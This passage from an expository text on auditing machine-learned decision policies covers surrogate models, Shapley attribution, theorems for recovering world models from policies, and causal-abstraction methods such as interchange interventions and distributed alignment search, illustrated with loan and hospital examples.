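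The choice between editing entries freely and preserving their usual correlations also affects attribution methods, which divide the credit for a decision among the inputs. Many use Shapley values, which average the effect of learning an input over every order in which the inputs could be learned. In the example, the overall approval rate is 0.6, so an approved applicant has a gap of 0.4 to explain. The interventional version sets inputs by hand and ignores correlations. It gives all 0.4 to income for the income policy and all 0.4 to district for the district policy. The observational version fills in unknown entries with values that usually accompany the known ones. Since district and income go together in the file, it gives 0.2 to each under both policies, so it cannot distinguish the policies.

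*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes interventional values as "true to the model" because they credit only the inputs that the model uses. In the experiments in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), interventional values were better for working out how to change a model's prediction, while observational values for a sparse model, one that uses few inputs, were better for finding which variables really mattered in the data. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender uses district needs interventional values.

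With the right perturbations, a surrogate can show which entries a policy responds to, where its thresholds lie and what would have changed a particular refusal. It can also help a regulator foresee harm, because if incomes in South rise, the district policy will keep refusing people who can afford a loan. But one network might use the district directly, while another estimates the applicant's income from the district and compares the estimate with 40,000. If the two give the same answer on every possible form, a surrogate cannot distinguish them.

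A real surrogate had a problem similar to the one in the district example. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) describes a tree with 100 leaves, distilled from a network that manages a small simulated power grid. The tree chose the same action as the network in 78.3% of test states, and it kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 trials, compared with 37 for the network. But when the researchers shuffled the inputs to see which ones mattered, they found that the network depended mainly on how heavily loaded the power lines were, while the tree depended mainly on how the equipment was connected. An engineer who relied on the tree to explain the network would have been wrong about which inputs mattered most to it.

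### Fidelity outside the sampled cases

A fidelity score is an average over a chosen sample of cases, and the disagreements between the fitted model and the policy may be concentrated in a few situations. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) fitted decision trees to policies that steer teams of simulated drones. For teams of five, the trees matched the policies in 97.9% of held-out cases. Of the disagreements, 68% occurred where a drone had at least three others within communication range.

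Small disagreements can also add up over a sequence of decisions. The drones' missions last up to 200 steps, and the trees differ from the networks in 2.1% of cases. In the worst case, the difference in the probability of a collision could be as high as

200 × 0.021 = 4.2

Since no probability exceeds 1, this bound guarantees nothing. Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated 10,000 missions with the original networks. The collision rate was 0.2%, close to the 0.3% they had calculated from the trees. The gap was larger for the chance of capturing all the targets, which was 48.2% for the networks and 43.8% for the trees. These simulations used random starting positions, and the researchers warn that drones starting in a cluster or near a boundary might behave differently.

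A surrogate can also have faults that the policy lacks. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong, and it played perfectly in 50 test games. A program that checked every possible start then found that the paddle could miss a ball that began near the edge of the screen. The original network did not make this mistake, though the researchers could not tell whether it made others. An auditor who found a fault like this in a surrogate for a lender's policy would accuse the lender wrongly unless they first ran the same case on the policy itself.

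Such checks assume that the policy behaves the same way under audit as in use, and an audited party can shape explanations based only on the policy's behaviour.

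## Recovering the model of the world behind a policy

A surrogate model doesn't show what facts about patients or borrowers a policy contains, such as how often people default after losing a job. The policy may not contain any such facts. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model. People who disagree often cite the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which proved only that some optimal controller of a system responds to the system's state in a fixed way. A controller that always did the same thing could meet that condition, so the theorem doesn't support their claim that any good controller must contain a model of the system it controls.

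Two recent theorems from Google DeepMind show that a policy must encode a model of its environment if it is competent across a wide enough range of conditions or goals. The proofs also give a procedure for extracting the model from the policy's decisions, without access to its weights.

### Policies that cope with changed conditions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider a policy that makes one decision from partial information. A causal Bayesian network describes the environment, and a utility function scores the result. Their theorem has five main premises:

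- The decision does not affect the variables that determine its payoff. A diagnosis meets this condition, but a treatment does not.
- No single policy is best under all conditions.
- The policy can handle any "local intervention" on the environment's variables, and any random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as "set it to yes" or "add 5". The policy knows which change has occurred but gets no retraining.
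- After every such change, the policy's regret stays below a bound, δ. Regret is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best possible.
- Whoever extracts the model knows the list of variables and the utility function.

If δ is zero, the policy's decisions determine the full causal graph and its probabilities for every variable that affects the utility. The only exceptions are finely tuned environments that would almost never occur by chance.

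The proof works by finding the point at which the policy changes its mind. Suppose a lender gains 10 on each loan that is repaid and loses 40 on each default, so that approval pays only if the chance of default is below 20%. An auditor wants to know what chance of default the policy assigns to people who lose their jobs. She hides the entries on the form and tells the policy that a share q of applicants have lost their jobs through some outside event, while the rest are certain to repay. The policy approves when q is 0 and refuses when q is 1. If it switches at q = 0.5, then

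0.5 × P(default | do(job lost)) = 0.2

and the chance of default after a job loss is 40%. For people who keep their jobs, she mixes in applicants who are certain to default. If the policy switches when eight in nine applicants have kept their jobs, their chance of default is 10%. The two figures differ, so the graph needs an arrow from job loss to default. The full method repeats such comparisons for every variable while holding the others fixed.

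If a policy is imperfect, the auditor can recover only a range for each probability. If its regret can be as high as 1 per application, it might switch anywhere between q = 0.45 and q = 0.55, and the auditor learns only that the chance of default after a job loss is between 36% and 44%. For people who keep their jobs, the range is 8% to 12%. These ranges do not overlap, so the auditor can still be certain that the arrow exists, but a weaker effect could go undetected. Richens and Everitt prove that for small δ the errors grow in proportion to δ, and that the recovered graph may omit weak arrows but contains no false ones.

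A test of the method used 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables. Even when regret could reach 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the method found the right causal structure about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The environments were tiny, and the policies' decisions were calculated rather than made by trained networks.

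They expected the result to extend to decisions that do affect the environment. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on that case.

### Agents that pursue multi-step goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose actions change their environment. The world model here is a table that gives the probability of each possible next state for each state and action. The environment has a finite number of states, and its probabilities never change. The agent can see the current state in full and can get from any state to any other. It receives a goal, which is either a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences, and must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

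Suppose an auditor wants to know how likely a drug is to bring a simulated patient's blood pressure down to normal. The procedure is as follows:

1. Give the agent a goal that involves administering the drug 100 times, each time from the same starting state. The agent can meet the goal in either of two ways, by getting at most k successes or by getting more than k.
2. Require a different first action for each option, so that the agent's first move reveals which one it is pursuing.
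3. Raise k from 1 until the agent switches to "at most k".
4. Estimate the probability as (k − ½)/100.

An optimal agent switches its first move when k reaches the median number of successes. If the drug works 70% of the time, the agent switches at k = 70 over 100 administrations, which gives an estimate of 0.695. With ten administrations it would switch at k = 7, for an estimate of 0.65. The auditor needs only the agent's first move for each k, so nobody has to carry out the trials.

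For a true probability p, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If p is 0.7 and the agent succeeds 90% as often as the best possible agent, the bound is about 0.10 for goals with 51 subgoals and 0.05 for goals with 201. An agent that succeeds only 10% as often needs 451 subgoals to reach 0.10. Even an agent that often fails must therefore encode an accurate model if its goals are long enough. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. For a side effect with a probability of 1%, the bound at 51 subgoals is 0.02, which is twice the probability. A competent agent could therefore be badly wrong about that side effect.

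The theorem does not cover agents that plan only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices, even if optimal, put no limits on the transition probabilities. If all actions had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, whatever the probabilities were. Many policies regulators care about make a single decision, such as a diagnosis or a loan refusal. For those, only the 2024 theorem is available, and it requires a demanding range of changes.

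The researchers tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained ten agents at each of several levels of experience. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities:

| Steps of experience | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 100 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
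| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's premise, but the procedure still recovered a fairly accurate model from the experienced agents. The agents had built an explicit world model from their experience and used it to plan, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model that is known to exist. It does not test whether a network trained without an explicit world model would develop one. The agents' own models probably also explain why the error for the least experienced agents stayed near 0.155, since using deeper goals cannot correct what an agent has learned wrongly.

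A table of transition probabilities also contains less causal information than the graph in the 2024 theorem. If a patient's heart rate and blood pressure both change within one step, the table usually cannot show which change caused the other. The theorem used to recover the table also assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, but no hospital record is that complete. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses that restriction.

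### Accurate predictions from a wrong map

A model can make excellent predictions in familiar conditions without having a coherent world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan, whose street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with some noise in the street lengths, and one from random walks. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were legal. For trips not in its training data, the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. A probe could recover the taxi's current intersection from the models' hidden activity more than 90% of the time.

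Legal next moves are weak evidence, as the researchers show with a simplified version of Connect Four, in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If the board is 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it knows nothing about the board. They therefore ran two stricter tests. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If two routes lead to different situations, the model should allow the continuations that tell them apart. A perfect score on each measure is 1:

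| Training data | Same situation, same continuations | Different situations, distinguishing continuations found |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest routes | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A street map reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. Occasional errors do not explain this, because a map built from correct routes, with random errors added at the same rate, was much closer to the real one.

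The flaws affected performance as soon as conditions changed. The researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with the legal turn it rated least likely. When they replaced 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 66%, and when they replaced 10%, it fell to 6%. The random-walk model performed far better under these changes. This fits the two theorems, which guarantee an accurate world model only if a policy stays competent across many conditions.

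In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in physics. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun, and it predicted positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The transformer's predictions implied a different wrong law for each of five samples of solar systems. One of these laws was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which depends on one of the masses, m₁, but not on distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

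This test involves extra training, so it measures what the network readily reuses for a new task, and the network might encode more than that. The failure also depends on the network's design. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traces it to built-in assumptions that the transformer lacked, such as the assumption that nearby positions should have similar representations. It also finds that a transformer given a long stretch of the orbit learns a geometric model like Kepler's, whereas one given only a short stretch learns a force-based model like Newton's. An auditor who looked only at predicted orbits might not notice the difference.

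The measurements have weaknesses too. The scores for the Manhattan models depend on a threshold, because the researchers counted a continuation as allowed only if the model gave each turn a probability above 1%. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) avoids such thresholds by using adversarial sequences, and warns that probes can make a faulty world model look sound.

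### Policies trained on hospital or loan records

Training a policy on one hospital's records exposes it only to the conditions that occurred there. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To keep making good decisions without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another. A medical AI would need to have learned the same relationships, but good results on the old ward are no evidence that it has.

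A toy experiment in *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Caron, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2025) shows that a policy can score well in training and still do much worse when a relationship in its environment changes. The task resembles opening a door with a lever while a light, which has no effect on the reward, indicates whether the door is open. Three policies scored between 18.6 and 19.1 under training conditions. When the researchers reversed the relationship between the door and the light, a policy without a world model fell to 9.6. One trained with a predictive but non-causal world model fell to 1.3, because its model treated the light as a source of reward.

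An auditor usually can't ask the questions that the theorems require. A loan network has fields for income and debt, but none for a change in the applicant population, such as half of the applicants having just lost their jobs. Its output for a given form stays the same whatever the auditor assumes about the population, so there is no switching point to find. Likewise, a dosing policy trained for one objective has no input for a new goal.

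The regret bound is also hard to check, because lenders do not see whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, and hospitals do not see how patients would have done on another treatment. The records can be misleading as well. As da Costa Cunha and colleagues explain, experienced doctors may treat patients aggressively because they sense a severe illness that the record does not mention. Suppose that 100 patients are severely ill and 100 mildly ill, and that doctors treat 80 of the first group and 20 of the second. Treatment raises survival from 40% to 50% among the severely ill and from 90% to 95% among the others. In the records, 59% of treated patients survived and 80% of untreated ones did, although the treatment helps both groups. A policy trained on these records might learn to withhold the treatment. Richens and Everitt stress that if the causal structure can't be determined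 from the training data, no training method can guarantee a policy that handles all the required changes.

Other premises fail in ordinary cases. The multi-step procedure assumes that every state can be reached from every other, but a patient who dies can't return to an earlier state. The theorem needs fixed probabilities, but default rates change in a recession. The size of a loan can push a borrower into default, which violates the first premise of the 2024 theorem.

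The auditor may also be wrong about the policy's objective. Suppose she assumes that the lender breaks even at a 20% chance of default, but the policy approves only below 10%. If the policy is based on a 40% chance of default after a job loss, it will switch at q = 0.25. She will calculate a chance of 80%, because she mistakes the stricter threshold for a higher estimate of default.

### What the policy takes to be true

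Both theorems guarantee an accurate model of the real environment only because they assume a competent policy. An auditor may be more interested in a policy's mistakes. Richens and colleagues show that their procedure can also recover the agent's own world model, correct or not, if the agent acts almost optimally according to that model. For the hospital policy above, the recovered model might represent a helpful treatment as harmful, which would be a serious finding that the hospital could check in a trial.

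Richens and colleagues say that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to make decisions. For example, an enormous table listing the best first move for every state and goal would do no planning and contain no probabilities, but the procedure would extract the same world model from it as from an agent that calculates each move.

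## Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

To find out how a network arrives at its decisions, an auditor has to examine its hidden activity and test what each part does, because neither a fitted surrogate nor a recovered world model describes this process. A small causal model is a causal abstraction of a network if the two respond alike to matched interventions. Researchers test for this by changing some of the network's hidden activity during a run and checking whether the output changes as the small model predicts.

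### From cholesterol to constructive abstraction

The theory began with the question of when a detailed causal model and a coarse one can both be right about the same system. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which they can't. Doctors once thought that total cholesterol affected the risk of heart disease, but raising it increased the risk in some trials and reduced it in others. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the risk. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount, one by raising LDL and the other by raising HDL, so no rule that computes the risk from the total alone can be right for both.

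Rubenstein and colleagues call a coarse model an exact transformation of a detailed one if it fully meets the condition that Kekić and colleagues' two-variable summaries of policies meet approximately. If τ converts states of the detailed model into states of the coarse one, and ω does the same for interventions, the following must hold for every permitted intervention i:

τ(result of i in the detailed model) = result of ω(i) in the coarse model

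If the models contain chance, both sides are probability distributions.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, object that this definition is too permissive. A convenient choice of probabilities can hide real differences between the models, and so can a convenient choice of ω. They tighten the definition in four steps:

1. A uniform transformation must hold without help from particular probabilities.
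2. In an abstraction, τ determines ω, so nobody can choose the two independently.
3. A strong abstraction takes account of all potential interventions on the coarse model, whereas the weaker notions consider only a permitted list.
4. A constructive abstraction also divides the detailed variables into separate groups, one for each coarse variable.

Their voting example shows why the list of interventions matters. A campaign can run either or both of two advertisements to influence 99 voters in three groups of 33. The coarse model keeps the advertisements but replaces the individual votes with the number of yes votes in each group, and the overall total with the winner. This works if the only interventions are on the advertisements. But if someone makes voter 3 vote yes, it is unclear which intervention on the group's total would correspond to that. A claim that one model abstracts another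 is therefore relative to a set of interventions, and an auditor should ask which ones the researchers tried.

Theorists still discuss how the stricter notions relate. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats constructive abstraction as the central notion and as particularly useful for AI models.

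### Matching a network to a small model

Geiger and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025, adapt this theory to neural networks. The network is the low-level model, L, and the small causal model is the high-level model, H. An alignment map connects them. For each variable X of the small model, it has two parts:

- Π_X is the group of units that represents X.
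- π_X is a function that converts the activity of that group into a value of X.

The groups do not overlap, and some units may belong to no group. Let τ be the function that applies every π_X at once. H is a constructive abstraction of L under this alignment map if

τ(L after i) = H after ω(i)

for every intervention i on the network that has a counterpart ω(i) in the small model.

Suppose a lender's network has three hidden units. One computes income minus twice the debt (in thousands), one equals 1 for applicants with a past default, and one counts the words on the form but does not affect the decision. Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment map combines three operations, which here reduce the network to the two-line loan rule. The map drops units that represent no variable, such as the word counter. It groups units that jointly represent a variable, though this network has none.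 It also merges values, so that zero or more on the income-and-debt unit becomes "affordable" and any negative value becomes "not affordable".

Merging values can fail when they have different effects, as it does when LDL and HDL cholesterol are added together. If a past default stopped counting against an applicant whenever the network's income-and-debt unit exceeded 100, then values of 30 and 130 would both mean "affordable" but have different effects, so the two-line rule would not be an abstraction of that network.

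### A swap between two loan applicants

An interchange intervention lets an auditor set "affordable" to yes without knowing which pattern of activity means yes. The auditor copies the activity from a run on an applicant who can afford the loan, called the source, into a run on the applicant whose decision they are testing, called the base.

| | Income | Debt | Affordable | Past default | Decision |
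|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base applicant | 50 | 40 | no | no | refuse |
| Source applicant | 90 | 30 | yes | yes | refuse |
| Base with the source's "affordable" | 50 | 40 | yes | no | approve |

The last row is the small model's prediction. To test it on the network, the auditor takes these steps:

1. Run the network on the source applicant and record the activity of the units that supposedly represent "affordable".
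2. Run the network on the base applicant, and overwrite the activity of those units with the recorded values.
3. Let the later layers respond, and compare the decision with the small model's.

The network refused both applicants, so an approval after the swap can't be a copy of either original decision. If the copied units held the final decision, they would carry over the source applicant's refusal, and if they had no effect, the base applicant's refusal would stand.

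This swap would also produce an approval if the copied units held only the applicant's income. The network would then combine an income of 90 with a debt of 40, which passes the affordability test because 90 is more than twice 40. A source applicant with an income of 70 and a debt of 30 would distinguish the two explanations. That applicant can afford the loan, so copying "affordable" should still produce an approval. Copying only the income should produce a refusal, because 70 is less than twice 40.

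Geiger and colleagues explain that copying activity has an advantage over setting it to an arbitrary value: researchers can interpret the copied activity using the small model, which assigns a value to "affordable" for the source applicant. Researchers also use ablation, which removes some activity, for example by setting it to zero. Ablation can show that a network uses a concept, but not how.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

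A trained network rarely passes every swap. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the small model give the same output:

IIA = (1/N) Σ [L(b, X from s) = H(b, X from s)]

The sum runs over N pairs of a base input b and a source input s. L(b, X from s) is the network's output on b after it receives the activity for X from s, and H(b, X from s) is the small model's output after the same swap. The bracket equals 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't. If every applicant served as their own source, no swap would change anything, and IIA would measure only how often the small model matches the network's ordinary decisions.

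The same IIA can result from different kinds of failure. Suppose an auditor performs 200 swaps of "affordable" and the network's output matches the small model's prediction in 184 of them, for an IIA of 0.92. The 16 failures might be scattered among applicants whose income is very close to twice their debt, which would suggest that the network uses a slightly different threshold. Or all 16 might be among 20 swaps in which the base applicant is self-employed. The small model would then be wrong in 80% of the swaps for self-employed applicants, perhaps because the network has a separate rule for them.

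The 184 successes may also include swaps in which the small model predicts no change of decision. If it predicts no change in 120 of the 200 swaps, an auditor who swapped activity with no effect on the output would still score 0.60. If all 16 failures are then among the other 80 swaps, the network changed its decision as predicted in only 64 of them, or 80%.

IIA is one of several possible scores. Geiger and colleagues let researchers choose which interventions to test, how to measure disagreement and how to combine the results. They note that an earlier definition of approximate abstraction uses the largest disagreement instead of an average, which might suit a regulator worried about rare but serious errors. They also suggest that safety may require a perfectly faithful explanation for some kinds of input but not for others.

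### Distributed alignment search

Early studies tried out many groups of units for each variable and kept the group with the highest IIA. They assumed that separate variables occupy separate units, but networks often mix them. An example adapted from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, shows what can go wrong. Let a be 1 if an applicant can afford the loan and c be 1 if the applicant has a clean record, and let both be 0 otherwise. A network has two hidden units:

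h₁ = 0.94a − 0.34c

h₂ = 0.34a + 0.94c

It approves if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8, which happens only when a and c are both 1, so it makes the same decisions as the loan rule.

Suppose that an auditor guesses that h₁ represents "affordable". For a base applicant who has a clean record but can't afford the loan, h₂ is 0.94. If the source can afford it but has a past default, the copied h₁ is also 0.94. The total is 1.88 and the network approves, as the rule predicts. But if the source can afford the loan and has a clean record, the copied h₁ is only 0.60. The total is 1.54, and the network refuses when it should approve. There are four kinds of applicant and so 16 possible pairs, and this is the only one that fails. IIA is 15/16, or 0.94, even though h₁ is not the right variable. (Activity with no effect on the output would score 0.75 or less.)

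The right variable is visible from another angle. The pair (h₁, h₂) is a point on a plane, and rotating the axes by 20 degrees gives the same point new coordinates:

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = a

y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = c

If the auditor swaps y₁ instead of h₁, all 16 pairs agree with the rule.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation automatically. It works on all the units of a layer at once, and there may be hundreds or thousands:

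1. **Rotation.** Run the network on a base input and a source input, and multiply the layer's activity in each run by a rotation matrix, R.
2. **Swap.** Replace the first k of the base's new coordinates with those of the source.
3. **Rotation back.** Multiply by the inverse of R to return to the original units, and let the rest of the network run.
4. **Training.** Compare the network's output with the small model's, and adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the disagreement. Repeat with other pairs.

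In symbols, the new activity is

h_new = R⁻¹(K R h_base + S R h_source)

where S keeps the k swapped coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and K does the reverse. Two variables can have separate sets of coordinates in the same layer. The network's weights and the small model stay fixed throughout, so training changes only the alignment map. (A developer can instead train the network itself to pass the swaps, so that it follows a stated causal model.)

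DAS requires the researcher to choose k. In a layer with 1,024 units, that could in principle mean 1,024 separate searches. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, developed a version called Boundless DAS that learns the number of coordinates as well. Each coordinate gets a weight, m, between 0 and 1, and its new value is

(1 − m) × base value + m × source value

The weights depend on boundaries that start out blurred, so gradient descent can shift them gradually. The boundaries sharpen during training, and every weight is rounded to 0 or 1 for the final test.

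Both versions look for variables along straight directions in a network's activation space. Geiger and colleagues warn that some networks may represent concepts in more complicated ways that no rotation would reveal.

### The hierarchical equality task

Researchers developed DAS on a task whose input is four objects in two pairs. The correct answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. The obvious solution is to compare the objects within each pair and then check whether the two results are the same.

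For a small enough version of this task, a program can check every swap. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a network by hand to make it follow the natural method. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs. That gives 6,561 swaps for either comparison alone and 531,441 for both at once, and the network matched the small model on all of them.

Nobody knows in advance how a trained network solves its task. In their 2023 study of distributed alignment search (DAS), Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network that answered perfectly, then tested three small models that also solve the task perfectly as possible explanations of how the network works. The table gives the best interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for each method in any layer. Guessing would score about 0.50.

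| Variables in the small model | DAS | Brute-force search over groups of units | Whole-unit alignment closest to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Left comparison only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

Without the rotation, the researchers would have concluded that the network did not follow the natural method. DAS found both comparisons in the first layer. The best score fell to 0.67 in the second layer and 0.53 in the third, perhaps because the network had already begun to combine the two results.

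A high score for a comparison does not by itself show that the network has made the comparison. On the loan policy, copying the source's income and debt together would also carry over whether the source can afford the loan, so every swap would succeed even if the network had not yet compared the two amounts. To check for this, the researchers searched the coordinates that represented the left comparison for the first object's identity. The best score was 0.51, so the network seems to have stored the result of the comparison and not the objects.

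A language model gave the opposite result. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, an earlier transformer, to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a variable for whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 1.00. But the same check recovered the word's identity from those coordinates with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT had stored the two words side by side at that point, rather than a judgement about whether one implies the other. An auditor who found "affordable" in a lender's network should run this check before telling a regulator that the network has the concept.

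The researchers measured these scores on the same data they used to train the rotation, and each score is the best of three attempts. They also ran DAS on networks with random weights, which can't do the task. DAS could not raise IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because a large random network has more candidate representations for DAS to search.

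### How Alpaca checks a price

Wu and colleagues applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, a language model from 2023 with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They prompted it to answer yes only if an amount was between two prices. With limits of 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, for example, the correct answer was yes for 3.50 and no for 9.50. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

The researchers wrote four small models of how it might do this. All four solve the task perfectly, so nobody could choose between them from correct answers alone.

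| Small model | Internal variables | Best IIA | Approximate IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower limit; whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The two limits, stored as one variable | 0.72 | 0.60 |

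A swap here works much like the one between the loan applicants. Suppose the limits are 3.00 and 8.00, the base amount is 2.00 and the source amount is 9.00. The correct answer to both is no. Copying "above the lower limit" from the source should change the base's answer to yes, because 2.00 is below the upper limit. The high scores for both boundary models suggest that Alpaca makes these comparisons. The two models are compatible, since the left-boundary model does not specify how Alpaca handles the upper limit.

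The best alignments were around the tenth of Alpaca's 32 layers, shortly after the amount in the text. Each variable needed only 5% to 10% of the coordinates. The researchers then tested whether the alignments held up in other conditions:

- **Different limits.** They trained an alignment for the left-boundary model on prompts with limits of 5.49 and 8.49, where IIA was 0.94. On prompts with limits of 2.51 and 5.51, it was 0.95.
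- **Irrelevant text.** They put 20 random passages in front of the instructions. IIA for the model with both boundaries was 0.83, compared with 0.86 originally.
- **Different answers.** They asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". IIA was again 0.83, although the alignment worked less well in the last few layers, where Alpaca prepares its answer.
- **Wrong answers.** On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca got wrong, IIA was still 0.71. The researchers suggest that it used the same mechanism and narrowly missed the right answer.

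Such checks are necessary because the method can find alignments even in a network that cannot do the task. In an untrained network of the same design, it found alignments with an IIA of up to 0.69, slightly more than the 0.66 from always giving the most common answer. The score fell to zero on the robustness checks. According to Wu and colleagues, very large networks may be especially prone to such chance findings.

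Even a correct small model would not have scored 1.00 on Alpaca, because all four describe a perfect solver and Alpaca's 85% accuracy largely limits IIA. A small model could reach 1.00 only if it also explained Alpaca's mistakes, which would make it more useful for an audit.

A low interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) doesn't prove that a network lacks the variable, because the network may represent it in a way that a rotation can't capture. Wu and colleagues say that a perfect IIA would identify a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one, and there are now proofs that a high IIA can be misleading.

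### Causal scrubbing

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed a related test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. An interchange intervention usually gives a variable a new value and checks that the output changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing replaces activity in ways that should make no difference and checks that the network still performs well.

In the procedure Geiger and colleagues describe, the researcher first states which parts of the network represent which variables of the small model. A program then replaces the activity on every connection in the network with activity from another input. If the hypothesis treats the connection as irrelevant, that input is chosen at random. Otherwise, it is one for which the relevant variable has the same value. For an applicant who can't afford a loan, the activity for "affordable" could come from anyone else who can't afford one. If the hypothesis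 is right, the lender's decision should stay the same after all these replacements.

The test measures the share of the network's original performance that remains. Because it replaces activity throughout the network, it can expose a part that the hypothesis wrongly omits. But it does not intervene on the small model, so it does not check whether setting "affordable" to yes has the effect the model predicts.

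### Different models for different inputs

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.70 is hard to interpret, because the small model might be right about most inputs or might misdescribe the network completely. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) try to resolve this ambiguity by using different small models for different inputs.

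They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. It might add the first two and then the third, or use another order. DAS could find each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. Between those layers, no small model with an intermediate step fitted well, though the one that adds the first two numbers first came closest. The researchers concluded that the network represents different quantities for different inputs at those layers.

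Their method divides the inputs among the candidate models:

1. For each candidate, test the swaps between every pair of inputs.
2. Rank the inputs by how well their swaps agree with that candidate.
3. Add inputs to the candidate's group in that order, and stop before the group's IIA falls below a chosen threshold.
4. Keep the largest group, remove its inputs and repeat with the rest.

Any remaining inputs go to a trivial model that specifies no intermediate steps. It is always accurate, but it doesn't show how the network processes those inputs. The researchers therefore report the share of inputs that the other models explain, which is a form of coverage.

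Accuracy trades off against coverage, the share of inputs a causal model explains. In a second task, GPT-2 small judged whether logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)" were true, with 64 possible inputs. When the researchers required an IIA of 1.00, no single causal model in the comparisons they describe explained more than about half of the inputs. One combination of models explained 75% and another 88%. When they accepted an IIA of 0.80, every causal model explained all the inputs, so combining them brought no benefit. A regulator told only that a causal model of a lender's policy had an IIA of 1.00 would not know whether it covered half of the applicants or nearly all of them.

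The method has two drawbacks for an audit. First, it sorts inputs into groups by their scores, so it produces a list of inputs rather than a rule for telling the groups apart. The list can be complete when there are only 64 or 1,000 possible inputs, but a lender will receive applications that are not on it. To predict how the policy will treat a new applicant, the auditor would have to find out what the members of each group have in common. Second, each group's score covers only swaps between inputs in that group.

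### What the auditor has to supply

All these tests start from a small model written by a person. DAS searches for where a network represents "affordable", but a person has to propose that variable first. Pîslar and colleagues note that infinitely many algorithms solve any given task, since anyone can add useless steps. The Alpaca study tested four sensible models, but if Alpaca had used a fifth method, the study could only have reported low scores. A lender's policy is even harder to model, because the regulator can't assume that it follows any sensible rule.

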